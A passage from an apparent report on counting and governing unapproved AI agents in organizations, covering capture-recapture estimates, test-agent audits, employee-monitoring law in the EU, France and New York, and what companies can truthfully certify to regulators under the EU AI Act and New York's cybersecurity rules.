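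The ratio was similar in the first edition of the study, with 0.24 models and 0.68 components per repository, according to Snyk's *2026 State of Agentic AI Adoption* (2026). But both averages were about three times as high as in the second edition. AI use is unlikely to have fallen by two-thirds in six months, so the difference probably comes from the second edition's much larger and more varied set of repositories.

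### Estimating what two searches missed

Biologists often use a method called capture-recapture to count animals they can't see. They catch some frogs in a pond, mark them and let them go, then later check how many frogs in a second catch have marks. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, gives an example with 41 marked frogs and a second catch of 62, six of them marked. Since about 10% of the second catch had marks, the first catch was probably about 10% of the frogs in the pond, which would then hold about 424. A version of the formula by the statistician Douglas Chapman, which corrects for small samples, gives 377.

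A company can use two searches in place of the two catches. Suppose a computer scan finds 120 agents on a company's laptops, and a review of permission records finds 90 agents on the same laptops. Both lists contain 45 of the same agents. These numbers are invented. The company has found

120 + 90 − 45 = 165 different agents.

Half of the agents in the permission records also appear in the scan. If the scan found half of all the agents, there should be about 240. Chapman's formula gives nearly the same answer:

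N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

N = (121 × 91) / 46 − 1 ≈ 238

Here N is the estimated total, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers on the two lists, and m is the number on both. About 73 agents are on neither list. The usual formula for the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √[(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / ((m + 1)²(m + 2))] ≈ 38,

so the total is probably between 200 and 276. The two searches together have a coverage of

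165 ÷ 238 ≈ 69%,

with a range of about 60% to 82%.

The margin of error grows quickly when the lists share few entries. With only six marked frogs in the second catch, the same formula gives a range of roughly 150 to 600. A company with six agents on both lists would know that it had missed many agents but would have only a rough idea of how many.

Geer also describes a method for people who have only one way of searching. They remove what they find, then search again with the same effort. If the first search finds 78 frogs and the second finds 57, the catch has fallen by 27%. The first search therefore probably removed about 27% of the frogs, which puts the original total at about 290. A company could similarly set aside the agents it has already recorded and search again. But agents that are easy to detect tend to turn up first, so the second search may find few because the rest are harder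 to detect. New agents that employees start between the searches would also distort the result.

### When the estimate is wrong

Zander, Andrew and Armitage (2017), in *Collaborative and Privacy-Preserving Estimation of IP Address Space Utilisation*, list four common assumptions behind these methods. Applied to agents, they are:

- Each agent has an identifier that allows people to match it across the lists.
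- Both searches cover the same set of agents.
- Every agent is equally likely to be found.
- Finding an agent with one method does not change its chance of being found with the other.

Zander and colleagues acknowledge that real data almost always break the last two. Some of the possible errors are large. The table keeps 120 and 90 agents on the two lists and changes only the number on both:

| Situation | On both lists | Estimated total |
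|---|---|---|
| Everything matched correctly | 45 | 238 |
| Ten real matches missed | 35 | 305 |
| Ten different agents matched by mistake | 55 | 196 |
| Methods that mostly search different places | 5 | 1,834 |

The last row could describe a company that compares a laptop scan with a list of agents on vendors' platforms. Few agents could appear on both, so the small overlap is almost useless for estimating how many the company missed. Methods chosen to cover each other's gaps help find agents but are poorly suited to this calculation. The same problem arises if one search is in June and the other in November, because an agent built in August could not appear on both lists.

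More often, both methods find the same easy agents, which pushes the estimate down. Suppose the company really has 420 agents, of which 100 are well-known products and 320 are home-made scripts:

| Kind of agent | Actual number | Computer scan | Permission records | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known products | 100 | 80 | 50 | 40 |
| Home-made scripts | 320 | 40 | 40 | 5 |
| Total | 420 | 120 | 90 | 45 |

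The three totals are the same as before, so Chapman's formula still gives 238, with an interval of 200 to 276. The company has 420 agents, but no one could detect the error from the totals alone.

Estimating each group separately helps. The formula then gives about 100 known products and 279 scripts, a total of 379. The script estimate has a margin of about 177 either way, because only five scripts were on both lists. Geer reports similar advice from a 1993 study of software design reviews by Vander Wiel and Votta, which recommends grouping faults that are equally easy to find and making each group large enough that several reviewers find some of the same faults.

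A third list makes it possible to estimate how strongly the first two are related, as Zander, Andrew and colleagues (2013) explain in *Estimating IPv4 Address Space Usage with Capture-Recapture*. With three lists, each listed agent falls into one of seven combinations, such as being on the first and third lists only. A statistical model fitted to the number of agents in each combination estimates how many agents are on none of the lists. The model still requires an assumption about how all three lists are related, which the data cannot confirm.

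Adding more lists cannot account for agents that none of the methods could find. For internet addresses, Zander and colleagues give the example of a printer behind a firewall that neither contacts the internet nor answers requests. An agent could be just as hard to find if it runs on an employee's own computer and works only with files copied from the office. A company should therefore describe the total as an estimate of the agents its methods can reach, such as agents that use company data on managed laptops.

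### How well capture-recapture has worked

Software teams have used capture-recapture to decide when to stop looking for defects. If several reviewers keep finding the same defects, few probably remain, but many defects found by only one reviewer suggest that more are hidden. In an example from *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018), six batches of reports contained 12 different bugs, seven of which appeared only once, and the method gave an estimated total of 24. According to *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014), the method needs at least four reviewers for good results, so an estimate based on only two lists of agents may not be reliable.

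Zander and colleagues used the technique to estimate how many internet addresses were in use, a problem closer to agent discovery. In 2013, they combined scans of the internet with records such as game-server logs and Wikipedia edits. The scans alone found 524 million addresses in use, and all the sources together found 714 million. Using the model, they estimated the total at 950 million to 1,090 million. In 2017, they compared their estimates with records from seven networks. The estimates were much closer to the known numbers than a count of observed addresses was, in some cases ten times closer. On each network, at least five sources had found a substantial number of addresses, which is far more evidence than most companies will have about their agents.

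No published study appears to have used the technique to count an organization's agents. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested it on agents' actions instead. Theodoro replayed recorded sessions and, for 15 to 45 seconds, shut down the programs that collected two kinds of log, so that both logs lost real records. A third record showed the final state of the system, such as files the agents had changed. A separate program kept the true count of 316 to 353 actions per run.

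| Estimate | Runs in which the 95% interval contained the true count |
|---|---|
| Both logs and the final state, with a widened interval | 269 of 277 |
| Chapman's formula, logs combined and compared with the final state | 250 of 277 |
| Chapman's formula, one log compared with the other | 10 of 277 |

Theodoro excluded another 23 runs, mostly because of timing problems. Counting all of them as failures would lower the best result from 97% to 90%. All the runs used the same test system, so the figures may not apply elsewhere, but the difference between the last two rows is very large. Both logs lost records in the same outages, so comparing them revealed little about what both missed, while the final state had different gaps.

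A company should avoid comparing two scanners that use similar catalogs. If neither catalog includes OpenClaw, both scanners may miss it, and their close agreement on other products will make coverage look more complete than it is. A computer scan and permission records are a better pair because they usually miss agents for different reasons.

In simulations, Theodoro also made the logs 20% more likely to lose actions that the third record could not show. The interval then contained the true count only 19% of the time, although it was barely wider than before. When Theodoro simulated matching errors by duplicating one in twenty lines in all three records, the interval contained the true count only 9% of the time. Because an estimate can look precise and still be badly wrong, a company has to judge its lists by how it collected them.

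### Planting test agents

An organization can also test its search directly by planting agents and checking which ones its security team finds. The test agents can be harmless, like those that Canale and Soulis wrote for their detector. An agent that reads a mailbox of invented messages would be a better test of permission records. Someone outside the security team should keep a list of the test agents, with a removal date for each, and the team should not know where the agents are.

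Suppose a company plants 20 test agents and checks the results after one day and after 30 days. These numbers are also invented:

| Test agent | Planted | Found within 1 day | Found within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known product on a laptop | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Home-made script on a laptop | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Agent on an approved platform | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Agent in a personal cloud account | 5 | 0 | 1 |
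| Total | 20 | 8 | 14 |

The team found 40% of the 20 test agents within a day and 70% within 30 days. With so few agents, the 95% interval for the 30-day figure runs from about 46% to 88%. The company should also report the six agents that nobody found, because averaging only the times for the other 14 would make the search look faster than it was.

The 70% depends on this mix of agents. If half of the company's real agents ran in personal cloud accounts and the rest were split equally among the other three types, the same detection rates would give only 53% coverage. The rows are therefore more useful than the total, and they show where to improve the search. The company might start by checking why its permission records led to only one of the agents in personal cloud accounts.

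Planted agents can expose gaps that capture-recapture can't, because the company knows they exist even if every method misses them. But a company can plant only the kinds of agent it has thought of. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), Briand and colleagues made their tests of software inspections more realistic by putting real defects back into four requirements documents, including some defects that developers had found only later in a project. A company could similarly plant copies of agents it once overlooked, such as one it discovered only after a mistake in customer records.

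Repeating the test every few months would show whether coverage is improving. It would also give security teams a better basis for confidence than the impression behind the 68% figure in the Cloud Security Alliance survey.

### Why every count needs a date

In one of Canale and Soulis's tests, every detector missed an agent that ran for five seconds and stopped before the scan began. Canale and Soulis note that many home-made scripts run this way.

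Short-lived agents also make the total depend on the period it covers. Suppose ten agents are running in a company's software pipelines at any moment, and each runs for six minutes. A scan finds at most ten, but the company starts 100 an hour and 2,400 a day. For an inventory, it usually makes more sense to count the jobs that start the agents, since a job defined in one file may start hundreds of them.

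The set of longer-lived agents changes too, as employees install tools, leave the company or let subscriptions lapse. Zander and colleagues found that two consecutive scans of the internet, at least three months apart, had only 60–70% of their addresses in common. The set of agents may change faster or slower than that, but a count from March is poor evidence of what is running in December. Each count should give the dates of the search, the unit counted, and the share of computers and accounts covered.

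A company that compares its inventories from two dates also has to consider whether its search improved between them. If it has 200 agents all year and finds 50% of them in June and 80% in December, its inventory will grow 60%, from 100 to 160, even though the number of agents has not changed.

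## Employee privacy and what happens to agents that are found

A security team can find more agents by scanning more often, decrypting more traffic and keeping logs for longer. These measures also collect more information about employees, and the law limits how much an employer can monitor them. When the team finds an agent, the company has to decide what to do with it and whether to tell the person using it.

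### Data protection rules in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people. This usually includes a record that an agent ran on a particular laptop at 9:14, because most laptops have one user. The employer therefore needs a legal basis for collecting the record.

Consent rarely works as that basis. In its opinion *Avis sur le traitement des données à caractère personnel* (2018), the Article 29 Working Party, the EU's former group of data protection authorities, considered consent very unlikely to be valid at work unless employees can refuse without suffering for it. Most companies rely instead on their legitimate interest in securing their systems, which they must weigh against the interests of their staff. Canale and Soulis point out that public authorities can't use this basis for their official tasks.

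The most detailed recent guidance on a search of this kind comes from CNIL, the French data protection authority. Its non-binding *Recommandation sur le déploiement d'un serveur mandataire web filtrant* (2026) covers web proxies that filter employees' traffic. Under it, an employer can log the user, the computer's address, the time, the type of site and all or part of the web address. CNIL recommends leaving traffic to banking, health and government sites encrypted, and deleting the contents of decrypted requests unless they contain malicious code.

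That last recommendation creates a problem for anyone looking for agents, because a decrypted request with its list of tools is the best network evidence that the sales script is an agent. The guidance does not cover analyzing outgoing traffic, so a company that wants to search requests for tool lists has to justify the search separately. It could reduce the intrusion by having software record only that a request contained tools and discard the rest.

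CNIL expects employers to keep logs for six months to a year, and to justify and document any longer period. If a company keeps them for six months and learns in December that an employee's agent has been using an unlisted relay since March, it can no longer tell from the logs when the agent started. Short retention still matters, because even limited records reveal more as they accumulate. Agent Detector reads no prompts or files, but Canale and Soulis acknowledge that its hourly findings add up to a timeline of when a person works with an agent.

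An employer may also have to write a data protection impact assessment, which examines whether the monitoring is necessary and what risks it creates for employees. CNIL recommends one when a proxy meets at least two of four criteria: sensitive data, large-scale collection, vulnerable people and systematic monitoring. Employees can count as vulnerable because their employer has power over them, so a proxy that logs a whole workforce will usually meet at least two. The employer should also explain the monitoring to each employee by the time they join, and say that the proxy handles their traffic when they work from home.

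These rules may change. On October 21, 2026, the Council of the EU announced the position on simplifying them that it will take into negotiations with the European Parliament (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the Council wants to keep the current definition of personal data.

### French works councils and New York's notice law

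According to French Business Law's translation, the French Labor Code also requires an employer to inform and consult the works council, which represents the staff, before deciding to introduce any means of monitoring employees' activity. Canale and Soulis note that this applies to companies with at least 50 employees. CNIL recommends involving the council even when the law does not require it.

France's Court of Cassation treats evidence from an employee-monitoring system as unlawful if the employer did not first consult the council and inform staff, according to the law firm CMS's *Exploitation du fichier de journalisation informatique à des fins probatoires*. A company that found the sales script with an unannounced scanner could therefore have trouble using the result to discipline the analyst.

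Monitoring has to be proportionate even when employees have been told about it. CNIL fined a real estate company €40,000 for excessive monitoring through software on some employees' computers, according to Arthur Cox's *Employee monitoring at work* (2025). *Surveillance des salariés* (2023), a summary by the EU agency Eurofound, explains that an employer can normally open messages on a work computer but not those clearly marked as personal. A search of mailboxes for receipts from model providers would have to exclude those personal messages.

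New York asks much less of employers. The text in the New York State Senate's *Employers engaged in electronic monitoring; prior notice required* (2022) requires private employers that monitor email, phone or internet use to:

- give employees written notice when hiring them
- have them acknowledge it
- post the notice where staff can easily see it

The maximum penalty is $500 for a first offense, $1,000 for a second and $3,000 for each one after that. The law firm Littler notes that employers of every size must comply, but need individual acknowledgments only from new employees. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts Employee Monitoring Notification Law* lists Connecticut and Delaware as states with similar laws.

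The New York section does not require an employer to show that the monitoring is necessary, limit what it collects or consult anyone. It also exempts systems that manage the type or volume of email or internet use, if they target no individual and serve only to maintain or protect computer systems. A proxy that blocks unapproved AI sites for everyone might qualify. A search through one analyst's traffic probably would not, and an inventory that the company also uses to check licenses might not either. An employer that has given the notice anyway does not need to determine whether the exemption applies.

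### Personal devices and accounts

Employees can run agents on their own devices, or use a personal AI account on a work laptop. Each puts different searches out of reach:

| Search | Personal device | Personal AI account on a work laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scan | Out of reach | Can find the program |
| Network monitoring | Only on the company's network | Can record the connection, but often not the account |
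| Provider's usage log | Out of reach for a personal account | Out of reach |
| Permission records | Can show grants to company data | Can show grants to company data |
| Expense records | Only if the employee claims the cost | Only if the employee claims the cost |
| Asking the employee | Possible | Possible |

When employees work on their own laptops, a company should usually control access to its data rather than ask them to install its scanner. For example, it could let only managed devices open the customer database. The scanner would collect information about employees' private lives, and their agreement to install it might not count as free consent.

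*Governing Bring Your Own AI* (Bello and Hastings, 2026) describes a 2026 case in which a community bank employee used a personal device and account to upload customers' names, Social Security numbers and dates of birth to an unapproved AI application. The bank reported the incident to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, then blocked unapproved AI sites and tightened access to its data. The tighter access is more likely than the blocking to prevent a repeat, because blocking sites on the bank's network would not affect a phone with its own connection.

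### Silent discovery and notices to users

According to Microsoft's guidance on deploying its local agent discovery, quoted by Canale and Soulis, "end users are not notified or affected". Agent Detector, by contrast, normally shows the user a notice if it finds an unapproved tool. The notice lists the AI tools on the computer, marks each as approved or not, and includes a link to the company's AI policy and a contact address. The window has no close button, and the user has to tick a box before its only button works.

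When the user accepts the notice, Agent Detector records the user's account, the tools and the version of the notice text. Acceptance does not give permission to keep the agent, so the notice reappears at every scan that still detects it. With hourly scans, a user could see eight notices in an eight-hour day, or 160 in a month of 20 working days.

The record shows that a program running under the user's account reported an acceptance, but it does not prove that the user read or even saw the notice. Any program with the user's permissions, including the agent that triggered the notice, can write the same record. Canale and Soulis suggest sending the acceptance to the detector's protected system component over an authenticated channel, which would make a forged record harder to create, though the user could still click without reading.

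The case for notices is that most people who run unapproved agents mean no harm and may not know the policy. A notice can point them to an approved tool while they are doing the work. It also gives the company some evidence that it told them about the policy. But notices also interrupt people whose software the detector misidentified, and users will probably stop reading a window they see eight times a day. Canale and Soulis did not test whether the notice changes what anyone does.

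Silent discovery shows no window when it finds an agent, so it avoids these interruptions and doesn't warn someone who might hide the agent. Agent Detector has a silent mode for a trial period because this lets a company measure false alarms before it interrupts anyone. Canale and Soulis recommend starting in this mode and turning on the notices later. In the EU, the company still has to tell employees about the monitoring in advance, and in France it may have to consult the works council before the trial starts.

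### Deciding what to do with an agent

Once the security team has found the sales script and spoken to the analyst, it has several options:

| Decision | What it could mean for the sales script |
|---|---|
| Approve | Add it to the inventory, with the analyst as owner and a date for the next review |
| Restrict | Let it read customer records and suggest changes, but not make them |
| Transfer | Move it to a company server and service account, with IT or a sales manager responsible |
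| Replace | Switch the sales team to an approved product that does the same job |
| Retire | Stop the script, revoke both OAuth grants, and delete the provider key and scheduled task |

Restricting the script on the first day would reduce the risk while the company decides whether to replace it. If the company retires the script, the team should also ask the teammate whether copies exist and check a month later that neither grant has returned.

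Research on older shadow IT gives some idea of what organizations choose. Canale and Soulis cite a study that used 35 interviews from 2015 and 2016 to trace what happened to 27 systems after organizations discovered them:

| Outcome | Systems | Typical circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Retired without a replacement | 4 | Technical and social problems, few users, an unimportant task |
| Replaced | 11 | The same kinds of problem, but a task the organization needed |
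| Kept, with IT taking over | 4 | A sound system, many users, strict IT policies |
| Kept by the business department | 8 | A sound system, looser policies, little trust between the department and IT |

The technical problems included outdated software and poor connections to other systems. The social problems often involved depending on one employee or supplier. Organizations usually dropped a system when it had both kinds of problem. For example, a recycling company retired a truck-routing program after its platform became outdated and the software supplier went bankrupt. Organizations were less likely to drop large systems, discontinuing only two of the eight.

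Trust affected how a replacement went. At an IT services firm, one person had built a planning database whose disorganized data caused serious planning errors. The firm replaced it but kept that person's knowledge in the project by involving them in building the new system. A reinsurance company instead left a disaster simulation with the department that had built it, because IT lacked the resources to learn how to maintain it.

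By this pattern, the company would probably replace the sales script, which is useful to a few people but depends on one analyst and a laptop. The company would benefit from involving the analyst, who knows which customer names are easily confused.

The study's findings cannot be used to predict how many agents a company will keep. Interviewers asked for cases that people considered critical or revealing, most of the accounts came from one person, and all the organizations were headquartered in Germany or Switzerland. The systems also predated today's agents, which can keep changing records while managers discuss what to do with the agents.

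### Whether bans drive agents out of sight

A company can ban all unapproved agents instead of judging them one by one. A common objection is that employees will hide their agents and the company will know even less. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found this argument in the literature on shadow AI. It is plausible, because someone whose agent saves an hour a day has a good reason to move it to a personal laptop, but it is a prediction rather than a measurement of what employees did after a ban.

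Bello and Hastings seem to offer numbers. They describe five levels of governance, from a ban with no technical controls to the use of all seven kinds of control in their model, such as web filters and tools that stop sensitive data from leaving. They then estimate how much of the protection in AI risk frameworks a company cannot enforce when employees use personal accounts:

gap = 0.77 × (1 − 0.9 × controls in use ÷ 7)

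The gap is about 0.08 with all seven controls and 0.77, the same as the starting value, with a ban alone. Bello and Hastings conclude that bans leave risk almost unchanged, but this follows from their assumption that a company with a ban uses none of the controls. If the company enforced its ban with two of the controls, the same formula would give a gap of 0.57.

The 0.77 is based on an assumption that companies can enforce only a quarter of the frameworks' protection on personal accounts. Varying that share from 15% to 40% gives a starting gap between 0.63 and 0.86. Bello and Hastings state that the model is not empirical. The formula does not include employees hiding what they do, so it cannot test whether bans cause hiding.

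There is little field evidence on what bans do. Samsung banned ChatGPT in 2023 after three engineers entered confidential material within about twenty days, but Bello and Hastings give no figures for what staff did afterward. Furstenau, Rothe and Sandner (2017), in *Shadow systems, risk, and shifting power relations in organizations*, studied why shadow systems persisted at a savings bank and linked this to shifts in power between departments, but a study of one bank cannot show what a ban does elsewhere.

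Strict rules may also deter unauthorized software. The study of 27 systems treats them as a deterrent, and the recycling company's subsidiary bought its truck program when IT had no strict rules against doing so. But the study covered only systems that existed despite whatever rules were in place, so it can't show how many others the rules prevented.

A company could easily misread a drop in unapproved agents after a ban. Suppose a scan finds 100 before the ban and 30 after it. Employees may have stopped using 70, or they may have stopped using 20 and moved 50 to personal laptops, where the scan doesn't find them. A list experiment before and after the ban could help a large company tell which happened. No published study appears to have done this for agents.

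### When agents create more agents

Decisions about individual agents may not be enough if agents create new ones faster than the company can deal with them. Canale and Soulis explore this possibility with a model of unapproved "artifacts", which include scripts, automations and MCP servers as well as agents:

Xₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ + σφ)Xₜ + ρAₜ

- Xₜ is the number of unapproved artifacts in month t.
- Aₜ is the number of employees using an unapproved agent.
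- ρ is the number of artifacts each of those employees creates per month with an agent.
- δ is the share of artifacts that the company retires or people abandon each month.
- φ is the share of artifacts that can create others.
- σ is the number of new artifacts that each of those creates per month.

If σφ is smaller than δ, the total eventually levels off. If σφ is larger, artifacts multiply faster than they disappear, and the total grows exponentially even if no more employees start using agents.

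In one illustrative case, each employee creates an artifact every two months (ρ = 0.5), and existing artifacts produce new ones equal to 10% of the total each month (σφ = 0.10). If only 5% disappear each month, the total grows without limit. If 15% disappear, and every employee eventually uses an agent, it settles at

0.5 ÷ (0.15 − 0.10) = 10 artifacts per employee.

A company with 1,000 employees would then have 10,000 unapproved artifacts. Each month it would lose 1,500, but existing artifacts would add 1,000 and employees would add 500. Finding and retiring artifacts would therefore stop the growth but leave the company with ten times as many as in the paper's example of ordinary shadow IT.

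Canale and Soulis chose these values to show how the model behaves. Nobody has measured σ, so there is no evidence that any company is above the threshold. They acknowledge that real growth would run into limits, such as computing budgets and a shortage of useful tasks.

The model may also be too optimistic because it treats the share of artifacts a company retires each month as fixed. A security team can review only so many in a month, however many there are. Suppose the team in this example can retire at most 1,500 a month and nobody abandons any. If the total rises to 12,000, existing artifacts add 1,200 and employees add 500, so the company gains 200 more than the team can retire.

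A company can start collecting the missing data by recording, for each agent it finds, whether a person or another agent created it and whether anyone asked for it. If almost all the agents trace back to a person's request, σ is probably low, at least among the agents the company can find.

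## What organizations can truthfully tell regulators

Regulators rely mostly on what a company tells them about its AI agents in registrations, annual certifications and answers to questions, and seldom search its computers themselves. An undiscovered agent can make one of these statements false even if the person who signed it believed it.

Suppose a recruiter at the sales analyst's company has also built an agent. It reads job applications as they arrive, decides what to look up about each candidate, and sends the hiring manager a ranked list. The company has not found this agent or the sales script when it has to describe its oversight of AI.

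### Four kinds of claim

| Claim | Example | With only the sales script undiscovered | With only the recruiter's agent undiscovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A process exists | "We keep an inventory of AI agents and update it every quarter" | True | True |
| The list is complete | "Our inventory contains every AI agent we use" | False | False |
| Every listed system is controlled | "Every agent in our inventory has a named owner" | True but misleading | True but misleading |
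| A use is absent | "We do not use AI to screen job applicants" | True | False |

The process claim remains true even if the company has missed an agent, because it covers only the company's own routine. It becomes misleading if the company offers it when asked how many agents it runs. Some companies could not make even this claim. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 IBM study of organizations that had suffered data breaches, in which only 37% had policies to manage AI or detect shadow AI.

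The percentage of listed agents that have owners can look better when a company searches less. Suppose a company lists 12 agents and truthfully reports that 100% have owners. It then searches properly and finds 100 more, of which 60 have owners. Now 72 of its 112 listed agents, or 64%, have owners. The company knows far more than before, but a regulator who compares the two percentages would think its oversight had worsened.

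Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues describe a related problem among Australian infrastructure operators, which are regulated on the assumption that their compliance documents reflect what staff do. Where staff use AI informally, an operator can appear compliant without records to show that its oversight works.

The riskiest claims are that a company does not use AI in a certain way, because a single agent can make them false and companies often make them without having searched. Only one of the 27 operators in the Australian study reported no unapproved AI use. It credited its early blocking of unapproved tools, but the blocking may not have covered personal phones.

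A general search for agents also gives such a claim only limited support. If a search finds 69% of a company's agents, and the recruiter's agent is as easy to find as the others, the search has a 31% chance of missing it. Home-made agents are usually harder to find, so the real chance of missing it is probably higher.

A company can check for one use of agents more reliably by starting with the data involved. It can list every account and program that can read job applications, then find out what each one does with them. This would probably reveal the recruiter's agent, because it has permission to read the mailbox. It would miss a recruiter who downloads applications and gives them to an agent at home, so the company should also ask its recruiters directly.

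### Who makes which statement

| Rule | Who makes the statement | What they state | Who receives it | Liability if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, registration | Providers of high-risk AI, and public authorities that use it | Which systems they supply or use | An EU database | Fines, though each country decides how far they apply to public bodies |
| EU AI Act, requests for information | The company that an authority asks | The answer to the request | A national authority | Up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover |
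| New York cybersecurity regulation | The highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer | That the company materially complied last year, or where it did not | The Department of Financial Services | Civil penalties |
| Bank guidance on models | The bank | Which models it uses | Its supervisor's examiners | Criticism and orders to fix the problem, and possible prosecution for a deliberate lie |

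None of these rules specifically requires a list of AI agents, so whether an undiscovered agent makes a company's statement false depends on how each rule defines what the company must count.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

Most of the EU AI Act's duties apply to high-risk uses, which include filtering job applications, assessing people's creditworthiness and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. Correcting customers' addresses is not a high-risk use, so these duties would apply to the recruiter's agent but not the sales script.

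The rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards and national arrangements were late. Under the amended text, shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the rules start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as toys and elevators.

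From then on, a deployer, meaning a person or body that uses an AI system under its authority, must:

- assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority
- monitor the system in line with the provider's instructions
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them
- tell workers and their representatives before using such a system on them
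- tell people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them

The recruiter may read every ranking before sending it on, but nobody has assigned or trained the recruiter to oversee the agent. The applicants don't know about the agent. It would be false for the company to state that a trained person oversees every high-risk system it uses.

Public authorities must register most high-risk uses of AI in an EU database before those uses begin. Private deployers do not have to register, but providers do, and a company that builds a high-risk system for its own use can count as its provider. A company can also become the provider by changing the purpose of a general-purpose system in a way that makes it high-risk, as it might by building an applicant-ranking agent on a general assistant. A private employer with no registrations is therefore implying that it has built no such system, though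 it may not have checked.

Some deployers also have to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights and send the results to an authority. This applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess credit or to price life and health insurance. The assessment describes one system that the deployer knows about, so an undiscovered agent does not make it false, but the deployer has failed to submit an assessment for that agent.

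For most private companies, the riskiest statements would be their answers to an authority's questions. Supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" can lead to a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €20 million. For small and mid-sized companies, the cap is the lower of the two amounts, so a firm with a turnover of €10 million could be fined at most €100,000.

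The text does not limit these fines to deliberate lies, but authorities must consider whether a company acted intentionally or negligently, what technical and organizational measures it had, and whether it reported the problem itself. A company that had searched for agents and kept the results would have a much better defense than one that had only asked its managers. Fines for breaching the deployer duties themselves can be higher, up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Deployer Complete Operator Guide*.

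At a private company, the high-risk rules will apply to a system already in use when they take effect only if its design later changes significantly. If the recruiter's agent started in October 2027 and its design never changed significantly, the company might have no deployer duties for it. But if the company doesn't find the agent until 2029, it may no longer have logs showing when the agent started or what the recruiter has changed since.

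Some transparency rules already apply. Angene (2026) reports in *Deployer obligations under the AI Act* that the European Commission confirmed it would begin enforcing them on August 2, 2026. One rule requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. An agent that an employee built to answer customers' emails could break this rule if the company counts as its provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) are meant to help companies apply these rules.

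The same amending regulation softened a duty on staff training. Companies once had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, but now they have to take measures to support it. A company can truthfully say that it runs such training even if some attendees later built agents without telling anyone.

### Is the employer the deployer?

All the deployer duties depend on who uses the system "under its authority". When a recruiter runs an agent without permission, the deployer could be the employer or the recruiter.

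The closest official guidance is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which are not binding and concern a different part of the Act. The Commission interprets "authority" as taking responsibility for the decision to deploy a system and for how it is used. If employees act within their employer's procedures and under its control, the employer is the deployer, not the employees. Neither passage deals with an employee who ignores the procedures.

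An employer could argue from this wording that it is not the deployer, because it never decided to use the agent and the recruiter acted outside its procedures. The recruiter might then be the deployer, because the Act exempts individuals only when they use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The European Commission counts any occupational activity as professional, which clearly includes sorting applications for an employer.

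That result would be strange because a recruiter would personally have to arrange trained oversight, keep logs and inform applicants, although the employer controls the mailbox and makes the hiring decisions. It would also reward employers for not looking for agents, since they would have fewer duties if they knew less. Applicants need the same protection whether or not IT approved the software that ranked them.

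The Commission also interprets "use" broadly. The term can include making an AI system part of an organization's processes, and for the practices the Act bans, it includes misuse. The hiring manager who invites the top ten candidates to interviews has made the agent's ranking part of the company's hiring process, even without knowing where the ranking came from.

The strength of each argument depends on the facts. An employer has accepted some responsibility for an agent if it lets staff build agents without a review, or if a manager knew about the agent and said nothing. It has a better case if it banned such agents and blocked the tools it could, and the recruiter used a personal account and laptop to get around the ban.

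Once the employer finds the agent, letting it keep running is a decision to use it. It would then be hard to argue that the agent is still outside the employer's authority. The employer should record the date it found the agent and what it did next.

Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle whether an employer is the deployer of an agent it did not authorize. Until the court does, an employer would be wise to assume that it is. It should not tell a regulator that it "deploys no high-risk AI" on the undisclosed theory that unauthorized agents don't count. Even if a court later accepted that theory, the regulator would have understood the statement to cover those agents.

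### New York's inventory rule and annual certification

New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks, insurers and other financial companies, made major amendments to its cybersecurity regulation, 23 NYCRR Part 500, in November 2023. Since November 1, 2025, companies have needed written procedures designed to produce and maintain a complete and accurate inventory of their information systems. The procedures must include a way to track details such as each asset's owner, location and sensitivity, and must set how often the company updates and checks the inventory.

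By April 15 each year, a company must file either a certification that it materially complied with the regulation during the previous calendar year or an acknowledgment that it did not. An acknowledgment must identify the sections concerned and give a timetable for fixing the problems. The highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer both sign the filing. A certification must be based on data and documents sufficient to demonstrate compliance, which the company must keep for five years. The filing due in April 2027 will be the first to cover a full year of the inventory rule.

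One missing agent probably does not make a certification false. The rule requires procedures "designed to" produce a complete list, and the signers certify only material compliance. A company whose procedures include no way to find agents is in a weaker position, especially if those agents can reach customer data. If a search in November suggests a company has missed a third of its agents, the signers should consider whether that gap is material before they choose which document to file.

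The regulation does not mention AI agents, but in October 2024 the department advised companies that use AI to keep an inventory of the information systems that use or rely on it. A company could still argue that listing the sales analyst's laptop is enough, but after that advice it would have difficulty defending its inventory as complete if it left out the program on the laptop that changes customer records.

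### Bank model inventories

Bank supervisors were asking for lists of models long before AI agents existed. In 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks to keep a firm-wide inventory of models in use, in development or recently retired. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority has had similar expectations since May 2024 for banks that use their own approved models to calculate how much capital they need, and it expects a named senior manager to take responsibility.

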